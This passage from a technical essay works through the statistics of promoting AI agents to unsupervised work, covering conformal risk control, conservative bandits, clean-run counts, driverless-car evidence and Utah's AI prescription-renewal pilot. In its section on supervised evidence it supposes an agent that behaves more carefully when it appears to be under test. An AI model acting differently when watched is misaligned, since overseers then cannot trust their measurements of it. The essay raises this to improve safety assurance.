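where ε bounds the average relative change in the chosen β when one record takes the place of another. With α = 5% and $B$ = 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a risk of 5.95%, and an ε of 0.1 allows 14.5%.

The extra term ε is needed because the same records are used to choose β and to estimate its risk, so the search tends to pick too large a β when the records happen to look good. In the refund example, one more wrongful payout among the 100 requests paid immediately would lower β from 3 to 1. Swapping one record for another would usually matter far less, but a shop with few records can't assume ε is negligible.

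Earlier versions of conformal risk control, the technique behind the method, have no such term. They adjust a setting, and making it more cautious never raises the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the procedure is perfectly stable under this condition, and that the guarantee follows from the stability. Without the condition, a bound on the average loss can fail. Prinster and colleagues construct a case with three loss functions in which a similar search, run on a setting that changes the loss itself, ends with an expected loss of 1.5α.

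Capping probabilities ensures that a 1% change in β changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, whatever the task. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how smoothly real-world losses vary with β.

The theorem also requires exact weights. After several rounds of updates, computing them would require considering every order in which the records could have arrived. The experiments instead use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover, treating all past policies as one mixture and estimating the largest weight from a sample of drafts. In the first round, all the records come from one safe policy, so the mixture is exact and only the largest weight may need estimating.

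### Average risk and high-probability guarantees

The theorem limits the average risk across the requests that may arrive and the records the shop might have collected. Suppose 90% of possible sets of records lead to a policy with 2% wrongful payouts, and the other 10% lead to one with 32%. The average is 5%, so the shop meets its target, but it has a one-in-ten chance of running a policy that is wrong on nearly a third of requests.

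A high-confidence safety test with δ = 0.05 and a 5% risk limit would rule out this situation, because at most 5% of possible datasets can lead to a policy above the limit. But the test wouldn't limit how bad those policies could be. If they were wrong every time and all the others had a risk of exactly 5%, average risk would be 9.75%, so neither guarantee implies the other.

A shop can use Markov's inequality to turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one. If average risk is at most 0.25%, the probability of getting a policy with risk of 5% or more is at most 5%. Leaving aside the stability term, the shop would have to set α twenty times lower, at 0.25% instead of 5%.

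*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims for a high-probability guarantee that holds throughout use. The model drafts each answer, and the system releases it only if its estimated risk of error is below a threshold certified using the evidence so far. Each of the $m$ candidate thresholds gets an error allowance of δ/(2m). A verifier must check every draft, including those the system withholds, which is practical for mathematics problems with known answers but expensive for refunds.

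Guarantees of this kind do not cover each individual action. If 10% of requests concern lost jewellery and the policy makes wrongful payouts on 41% of those and on 1% of the rest, the average is still 5%. The shop could calibrate jewellery requests separately if it had enough records of them.

### Three experiments

The medical experiment tested the method's statistics without using the cap. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 questions from four medical collections. GPT-4o had split these answers into separate claims. The researchers filtered out claims in which the model had low confidence, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. That share can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from 25% to 33%.

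The researchers tried 20 targets from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data, each with 70% for calibration and 30% for testing. Their method kept the false share at or below the target every time. It also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. One of these, Learn Then Test, is more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the results show control of the error rate according to its labels, which matches the actual error rate only if those labels are right.

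The second experiment used the cap in active learning, in which a program chooses which data to learn from next. The three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The program started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was least sure about. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible, which put about half of all records off limits, and set α at 0.2. The cap held the rate of infeasible choices to the target on all three datasets while prediction error fell.

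In the third and most demanding experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial test function that imitates protein design. A sequence is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 sequences that a simpler search had already scored. The model was then trained over 20 rounds to achieve higher scores, using a technique known to produce many infeasible sequences. Without the cap, more than 80% of proposals soon became infeasible. The cap let the user hold that rate down by choosing α, and scores still improved.

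Some capped policies did better than uncapped ones. In the sequence task, this happened with α above 0.6, and Prinster and colleagues suggest that the cap avoided wasted evaluations. An infeasible sequence uses up an evaluation and earns no usable score. For example, reducing infeasible proposals from 80 to 60 out of 100 would double the usable scores from 20 to 40. In the active-learning task, infeasible records came with noisier labels, so avoiding them gave the program cleaner data.

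This benefit may not carry over to a refund desk, where a wrongful payout costs money but is as informative as a correct one once auditors have found it. A tolerance of 60% is useful only where failures do little harm. The experiments are good evidence that the cap can control a measured error rate on tasks with one action at a time, but none involved an agent operating other software.

### Exploring with an earned surplus

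Conservative bandits limit a learner by what it has earned so far. A bandit problem is a series of choices among the same few options, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. Let $\mu_0$ be the expected reward of the current version and η the share that the company can afford to lose. After $t$ rounds the surplus is

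$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\eta)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the expected reward of the option chosen in round $s$. Each round with the current version adds $\eta\mu_0$. A round with a much worse option reduces the surplus, which must never fall below zero.

The company doesn't know the expected rewards of the new versions, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with confidence bounds:

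1. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the expected reward of each option.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound, which favours options that are either good or little tried.
3. It computes what the surplus would be after trying that option. For this it values every past and proposed trial of a new option at that option's present lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the current version and so adds to the surplus.

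Suppose the refund desk gets 90% of requests right and η is 10%. The floor is then 81%, so each request the desk handles adds 0.09 to the margin above the floor. A new agent has no record, so the lower bound on its success rate is zero, and its first request subtracts 0.81 from the margin. The desk must therefore handle nine requests before the agent gets one.

As the agent's record grows, its lower bound rises, which also raises the credit given for its earlier requests. If it keeps getting 93% right, the desk has to handle about 220 requests in total to offset the possible losses from the trials, and the agent's lower bound passes the floor after the agent has handled about 800 requests. (These figures use Wu and colleagues' simpler formula for the margin, with δ = 0.05 and the margin halved because the scores lie between 0 and 1.) If the shop allowed a loss of only 1%, the desk would have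 to handle about 9,400 requests.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the surplus never falls below zero. Wu and colleagues also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable and that their algorithm's loss is close to the minimum in the worst case. In simulations with five options and η at 10%, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as an unrestricted learner. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to options whose rewards depend on the situation, and uses the company's existing strategy as the baseline.

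Unlike the cap, this approach allows actions the baseline has never taken. A shop that has never closed an account without a second signature could use its surplus to try doing so a few times. But the surplus accumulates, and after the desk had handled 10,000 requests it would reach 900, enough to permit 1,111 wrong decisions in a row. The algorithm would drop an option that bad after a handful of failures, but an option with a good average could still lead to a rare, serious error.

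The guarantee also concerns expected rewards, so bad luck can push actual rewards below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the actual rewards, for uses such as health care and investment where a shortfall is unacceptable.

### Agents that take many actions

In both approaches so far, one action completes the task. An agent may take 50 actions, and small changes in their probabilities multiply. If each action in a sequence is 1.1 times as likely as under the safe policy, the whole sequence of 50 is about 117 times as likely. Capping each step separately therefore puts only a loose limit on how far whole episodes can depart from the safe policy.

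The shop could apply the cap to the whole trajectory, because the customer's responses cancel out of the ratio. But rejection sampling would then require the agent to draft the whole trajectory before carrying out any of it. The agent can redraft an unsent email, but it can't draft the customer's reply or take back a payment because the next step turned out to be too unlikely. The cap suits work the agent can finish in a sandbox before anything takes effect, such as a code change.

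Surplus rules have a similar problem. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that departing from the baseline can lead to a situation from which even the baseline recovers poorly. For example, once an agent has promised a customer a refund, handing the case to the clerk doesn't undo the promise.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with at most four rounds. In each round, a cheap model answers a question and an expensive one checks the answer, then a policy either accepts one model's answer or starts another round. The system may return several answers, but they must include the right one if any sequence of choices would have produced it. The method cut costs by up to 30% compared with other approaches. Training multiplies importance weights across rounds and clips the large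 ones, so the estimate is approximate. The guarantee holds only in the long run if the policy converges, or after a final calibration on held-out data. This calibration is probably the part most worth copying for longer tasks, because it tests complete episodes under the policy that will run.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the new policy. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a self-driving car whose driving affects how pedestrians move. They calculate how far a change in the car's plan could alter a pedestrian's path, and widen the safety margin by that amount before the car adopts the new plan. The aim is to keep the whole trip safe with probability at least 1 − α, and the calibration behind each update holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation needs a known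 limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and nobody has such a limit for customers who learn that a shop now pays at once.

### Computing the probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the complete output. A provider that holds both the new model and the safe one can therefore calculate the probability of the same output under each. A customer who rents the model depends on the provider for these probabilities.

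Long outputs make the ratio hard to use. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely than the old one does, the whole text becomes about 20,000 times as likely. With β = 3, the system would accept such a draft about once in 6,700 attempts. Much of that difference may come from wording that has no effect on the refund. The shop would rather compare the probabilities of paying, but many different texts lead to a payment, and the provider can't add up all their probabilities. The method is easiest to use when the agent picks from a short menu in a single step.

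Some systems also stop a model from choosing its least likely tokens, which gives some outputs a probability of zero and breaks an assumption of the theorem. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one to avoid this.

Capping is hardest in the case that matters most for autonomy, when a company removes a person's approval. The company then has to estimate that person's part in the safe policy, as it would for importance weighting or SPIBB, and Prinster and colleagues note that errors in estimated ratios undo the guarantee. When a company instead replaces one model with another, both policies are software, so it can compute their probabilities, at least in principle.

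## How much data a promotion requires

Premise 5 is that a company can gather enough data for a good agent to pass the test. This depends mostly on the failure rate the company will accept. A refund desk that accepts one error in 50 requests can collect the evidence in a few days, but a company that accepts only one disaster in a million actions may never collect enough.

### Runs without a failure

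The simplest evidence is a record with no failures. Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability ε, independently of its other runs. It then completes $N$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A company that promotes after $N$ clean runs wants this probability to be at most δ, so that an agent with a failure rate of ε or more seldom passes. Setting the two equal and solving for $N$ gives

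$$N=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With δ = 0.05, this is roughly 3/ε when ε is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 100 runs a day | Expected runs if a failure resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | under a day | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 1.5 days | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 6 days | 3,807 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 300 days | about 190,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 82 years | about 19 million |

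Even good agents often do not meet this requirement. An agent that fails 0.25% of the time, half the rate in the third row, has only a 22% chance of completing 598 runs without a failure. A company could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need 947 runs, and the same agent would still have only about a 32% chance of passing.

A common rule of thumb is to stop asking for approval after ten clean approvals. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. Even an agent that fails one time in four would have about a 6% chance of producing ten clean runs, slightly more than the 5% that the company accepts. The 25.9% is not the chance that the next action will fail, which would be 1 in 12 for someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely.

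The last column of the table follows that paper's own scheme, in which a rejection resets the counter to zero. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to reach a clean streak of 59. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 81, but even one that fails 10% of the time eventually gets there, after about 5,000 on average. A streak that comes after many resets is therefore weaker evidence than 59 clean runs at the first attempt, as with any test that a company repeats until the agent passes.

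*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* proposes a tolerance of 10% for reading files and editing documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands, and 2% for merging code or changing business logic. Thirteen of its 33 classes of action, including deployments, access to credentials and destructive commands, never qualify for unattended use, however clean the record, because they are unrecoverable.

These counts are minimums, because correlated runs provide less evidence than independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the correlation as uncertain. A record with no failures could then mean either that the system is reliable or that the runs merely repeat one another. In the paper's driving example, a failure followed by a long run of successes can eventually bring confidence close to certainty, because the change from failure to success makes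 strong correlation less likely. If every run needed a person's approval, a clean record may also partly reflect that person's rejections.

### A low failure rate over many actions

A low failure rate per action can still mean frequent failures. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent would average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. A task with 50 actions would have at least one failure 22% of the time.

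The company can instead start from the period it wants to cover. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of no failure in the next $M$ actions, and wants to be 95% confident of having that chance. It needs a failure rate low enough that $(1-\varepsilon)^M=0.95$, and a clean record long enough that $(1-\varepsilon)^N=0.05$. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

$$\frac{N}{M}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.$$

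The failure-free record has to be about 58 times as long as the period of unattended work it supports. At a constant workload, a year without a failure supports about six days.

### Proving an improvement

The safe rule compares the agent with the current arrangement, so a company usually has to demonstrate a difference between two averages. Suppose the agent and clerk together get 90% of requests right, the shop knows this figure exactly, and the agent alone gets 92% right. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. It shrinks to the size of the gain, 0.02, when

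$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.02^2}\approx 3{,}745.$$

These are direct trials, in which the agent makes the decisions and auditors score them. Even with 3,745 trials, the agent passes only about half the time, because its observed average is as likely to fall below 92% as above it. It needs about 5,300 trials for an 80% chance of passing.

If the shop can rule out rare disasters on other grounds, it can use the t-test, which requires about 500 trials for an even chance of detecting the gain and 1,100 for an 80% chance. Under either method, detecting a gain of 0.01 requires about four times as many trials as detecting a gain of 0.02. If the shop must also measure the baseline, using separate samples of equal size, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7,500 requests under each arrangement, or four times as many audits in total as when the baseline is already known.

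A refund desk can reach these numbers. Reaching them is much harder for an agent that does one large task a week, or for a company that replaces its model every few months and has to start again.

### Old records and long tasks

Direct trials give an unproven agent real decisions to make, so a company would rather learn from records it already has. Importance weighting makes this possible on short tasks but becomes unreliable on long ones.

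Suppose a task has 20 decisions, and at each one the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate always picks one particular action. An old record is useful only if the baseline made all 20 of the candidate's choices, which has probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get zero. Collecting 3,745 matching records would take about 3.9 billion episodes.

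The problem is milder when the two policies are more alike, but it still grows with the length of the task. If the baseline makes the candidate's choice 90% of the time, 12% of records match the candidate on every decision in a 20-decision task, 0.5% in a 50-decision task, and one in 38,000 in a 100-decision task.

A better statistical method can't solve this in general. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in the return from the candidate's exact sequence of 20 choices, which is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Unless the records contain that sequence at least once, they are equally likely in either world, and no method can tell which one the company is in. A 95% chance of having at least one such record requires about 3.1 million episodes, and each further decision doubles that number. Theorists call this an exponential lower bound for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating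 one policy's performance from another policy's records.

The lower bound applies when the result may depend on the whole sequence of decisions. If each decision had its own reward and no effect on later ones, half of the records would help evaluate each decision, and the company could add up 20 separate estimates. The company would also need fewer records if it could model the task as a few recurring situations. Software repair seldom meets either condition, because a mistake in the third step can make the next 17 useless, and the situation at each step includes everything the agent has done so far.

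Removing an approval step changes fewer decisions than this example does, so many more records match the new policy. But if the approver always blocks an action, the records contain no evidence of what that action would have led to.

### The evidence from driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

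To show that the rate is actually lower, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true rate. (Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer, and β is the chance of missing a real improvement.) With α at 5% and β at 20%, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842.

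| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Showing a 20% improvement on the human death rate takes about 41 times as many miles as showing, with a clean record, that the rate is probably no worse. The same ratio applies to other rare failures. If the refund desk makes a serious error in one request in 1,000, about 3,000 clean requests would show that the agent is probably no worse, but showing that it is 20% better would take about 124,000. Smaller improvements take far more data, and a 5% lower death rate would take 215 billion miles to show. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million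 miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Confirming a large improvement takes much less evidence, as driverless taxis show. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. Compared with average human drivers on the same kinds of streets, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The last figure implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the lower end of a 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 85%, if the human benchmark is right. The comparison follows methods from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

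An outside analysis supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in July 2026, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

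There are still too few miles to settle the question for deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the table. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and pools all its software releases. Strictly speaking, each release is a new candidate policy, and the oldest miles are the least informative about the software now on the road.

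Waymo removed the driver first and collected this evidence afterwards. Before each release, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the remaining risk is acceptable. This order matters for premise 5 because Waymo's record shows that a company with a large fleet can eventually prove a large improvement, but not that it can do so before the promotion.

### Confidence from gradual exposure

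Software engineers encountered similar limits much earlier. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

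Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how software improves as they remove bugs. They fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini instead asked how much a period of safe operation should add to the confidence that engineers already have. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recalls their answer for commercial aircraft. The flying done before certification adds almost no confidence that the probability of an accident is less than one in a billion per hour. Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about mileage alone, but considers it more realistic to take into account what engineers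 know before a car drives its first mile.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, build on this idea with an approach in which a company starts with little exposure, so that even a bad system has few chances to do harm, and expands as the clean record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how the method links each stage to a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period. A claim about the next month requires much less evidence than a claim about the failure rate over the system's whole life.

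A simplified calculation shows what prior belief such reasoning needs. Suppose the company believes with probability θ, before any operation, that the agent has no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, the company knows nothing about the failure rate $q$ that it causes. After $n$ clean runs, the probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,x\,(1-x)}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x},\qquad x=(1-q)^n.$$

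Since $q$ is unknown, the company uses the value that makes this probability highest.

| Prior belief that there is no dangerous fault | Highest probability of a failure before the clean record doubles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

A company with a 90% prior belief and 1,000 clean runs can allow another 1,000 with at most a 2.6% risk of any failure. If those are also clean, it can allow 2,000 more at the same risk. Without the prior belief, the 58-to-1 ratio above means that 1,000 clean runs support only about 17 more at a 5% risk.

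The belief also determines the initial risk. Before the first run, the worst-case probability of a failure is 1 − θ, or 10% in this example, so the company should begin with actions whose failure it can tolerate. A refund agent could start with $5 refunds. But a clean record on small refunds applies to large ones only if the agent handles both equally well.

It is hard to justify a 90% belief that an agent built on a language model has no dangerous fault. For the next 1,000 runs, a 90% belief that the failure rate is below one in a million is nearly as useful, since it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* likewise replaces perfection with a "safe enough" goal for cars. But even a small doubt can account for most of the risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) supposes 90% confidence that a mishap has a probability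 of one in ten million, and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong.

Gradual exposure therefore gives a different guarantee from the safe rule. A valid safety test limits the chance of a mistaken promotion whatever the agent's true failure rate, while the figures in the table hold only for someone who accepts the prior belief. A company that starts at 90% and a regulator that starts at 50% can calculate risks of 2.6% and 17% from the same clean record.

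### Ways to need less data

Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as one supplement to road tests. A simulated refund desk could process a million requests overnight, but someone would still have to judge the results. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

A simulator also can't reveal failures that its designers left out. If it omits a kind of fraud that causes one wrongful payout in 1,000 requests, a billion simulated requests won't show the problem. Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, has a related limit. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that people cause, but weaker evidence about new kinds that only software would cause.

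Simulation works better as a supplement to real trials. The shop can run the agent on many simulated requests and use audited real ones to correct the simulator's average error. If the simulated and real scores agree on 98% of requests, and errors in each direction are about equally common, showing the gain from 90% to 92% with the t-test takes about 135 audited requests instead of 500. The saving disappears if the simulator mispredicts the failures that matter most.

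Testers can also concentrate on dangerous cases. Suppose the shop wants to rule out a wrongful payout rate of one in 10,000, and such payouts can occur only on the 1% of requests that are fraudulent. It then has to rule out a 1% failure rate on fraudulent requests, which takes 299 trials without a failure instead of about 30,000. This is probably the largest reduction in trials available to most companies, but it requires a realistic supply of fraudulent requests and good reason to believe the other 99% are harmless.

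Pooling evidence across tasks also reduces the number of runs required. With 20 skills, ruling out a 0.5% failure rate for each skill takes 11,960 clean runs, while ruling out a 0.5% average rate takes 598, or about 30 per skill. But 30 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5% for any single skill, and the limit on the average holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for driving software, instead keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

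A company can also keep more of the evidence after a failure. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* mentions replacing the reset with a running Bayesian estimate. If that estimate starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, one rejection would raise the number of runs required for a 5% limit from 58 to 92, instead of returning the count to zero.

Pooling evidence across settings or versions again depends on prior belief. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence in a vehicle and 90% confidence that a new setting is no worse than the old one. With no earlier evidence, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting raise confidence in the vehicle to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and more old evidence would add little.

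More evidence from an earlier version can even weaken the case for a new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studies how evidence transfers to a new city or software version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is safer, enough clean miles with the old one can make further testing unnecessary. With a very large number of old miles, however, testing becomes necessary again, because in the worst case the remaining 1% doubt about the new version dominates.

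For AI agents, a higher benchmark score is a poor basis for such confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving consistently across repeated runs and handling reworded instructions.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can measure their rate sooner. Rabanser and colleagues count every breach of a rule, such as exposing personal data, whether or not it causes visible harm, and grade its severity separately. A shop could likewise count the refunds its agent pays without the required evidence, even when the claim turns out to be honest. If the agent does this on 2% of requests and one in 50 of those claims is fraudulent, the shop can expect about one wrongful payout per 2,500 requests from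 this cause. It can make this estimate before many wrongful payouts have occurred.

The estimate depends on a stable ratio between near misses and serious failures, and that ratio can change with the policy. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 that injure someone. At that ratio, we would expect about 10 serious crashes among Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, but there were about 3. Near misses overstated the danger in this case, but they would understate it for an agent that always collects the required evidence but very occasionally pays the wrong account.

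## Evidence gathered under supervision

Premise 3 is that the evidence was gathered under the conditions the agent will work in after promotion. Most companies gather evidence while people are reviewing the agent's work, then remove the review when they promote the agent. A company can therefore have enough data by the last section's standard without having measured how the agent performs unreviewed.

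### The gap between the record and the release

The safety test bounds how well the work goes under review, but the company wants to know how well it will go without review. At the refund desk, four things can make the two differ.

Reviewers filter out bad actions. If the agent proposes to pay a claim supported by a doctored photograph and the clerk refuses, the shop's records show the right outcome for that request.

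Reviewers also stop checking carefully. After 300 good drafts in a row, the clerk approves the next one without opening the photograph, and the draft is logged as correct.

The cases can change after release. Word gets round that the shop now pays at once, and more people send in false claims.

Finally, the agent may behave differently when it appears to be under test. For example, it might look up the order twice when its instructions mention an approver, but only once when they don't.

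These effects add up. The figures below are invented, but any real gap breaks down in the same way.

| What the shop could measure | Share right | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the clerk's log marks as right | 98% | |
| Requests that independent auditors find right, with the clerk reviewing | 96% | Careless checking |
| The agent's own decisions on those requests, before any correction | 93% | No clerk to correct them |
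| The agent's decisions on the requests that arrive after release | 91% | Different cases |
| The same, once the agent behaves as it does without a reviewer | 89% | Different behaviour |

A shop that relies on the clerk's log gets an estimate that is off by nine percentage points. A confidence bound doesn't cover this error because it accounts only for random sampling variation.

If supervision lifts a worse agent's score above the baseline, a larger sample makes a mistaken promotion more likely. Suppose the baseline gets 90% of requests right, and the agent would get 92% right under supervision in the long run but 88% alone after release. With the t-test at δ = 0.05, the shop accepted a 5% chance of promoting a worse agent, but this agent has about an 18% chance of passing on 100 requests, 50% on 500 and 95% on 2,000.

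### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented attempt to move an AI system from full review to little review is in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products, allowed the health technology company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with a chatbot. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs and may not start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance.

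The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one extension of up to a year allowed, and the service opened in January 2026. Review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
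2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the system has issued it.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to a physician.

Early news reports differed on what the 250 referred to. According to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement instead sets a single total of 250 patients for all drugs, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug.

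The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold either.

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed these cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least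 one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

Out of every 1,000 requests, the physician and the system would agree on about 850. They would disagree on 65 recommended renewals and 87 escalations.

The 97% is higher than the 91% partly because a second physician reviewed a renewal only if the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, only 83% of renewals would have had both physicians' approval.

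The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried mild risk.

### What 250 patients can establish

The published results are percentages without case counts, but the numbers in the agreement allow an estimate. If each of the first 250 patients makes one request, the system will recommend about 180 renewals. Agreement on 164 of them would be 91%, with a 95% lower bound of about 87% on the long-run rate.

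If none of the 180 renewals contained a serious error, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the true rate. If there were still none by the end of phase two, after about 900 renewals in all, the bound would fall to 0.33%. A rate of 0.33% would still mean about 330 serious errors in a year of 100,000 renewals.

The numbers are much smaller for any one kind of drug. If 4% of the patients take a blood thinner, phase one includes ten of them, and ten cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 25%. Requiring 250 cases for each class of drug would have helped considerably. The state has dealt with the riskiest drugs in other ways. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. It also proposed asking patients screening questions about bleeding before each renewal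 of three drugs that prevent clots, with a physician taking over if the patient answers yes to any of them.

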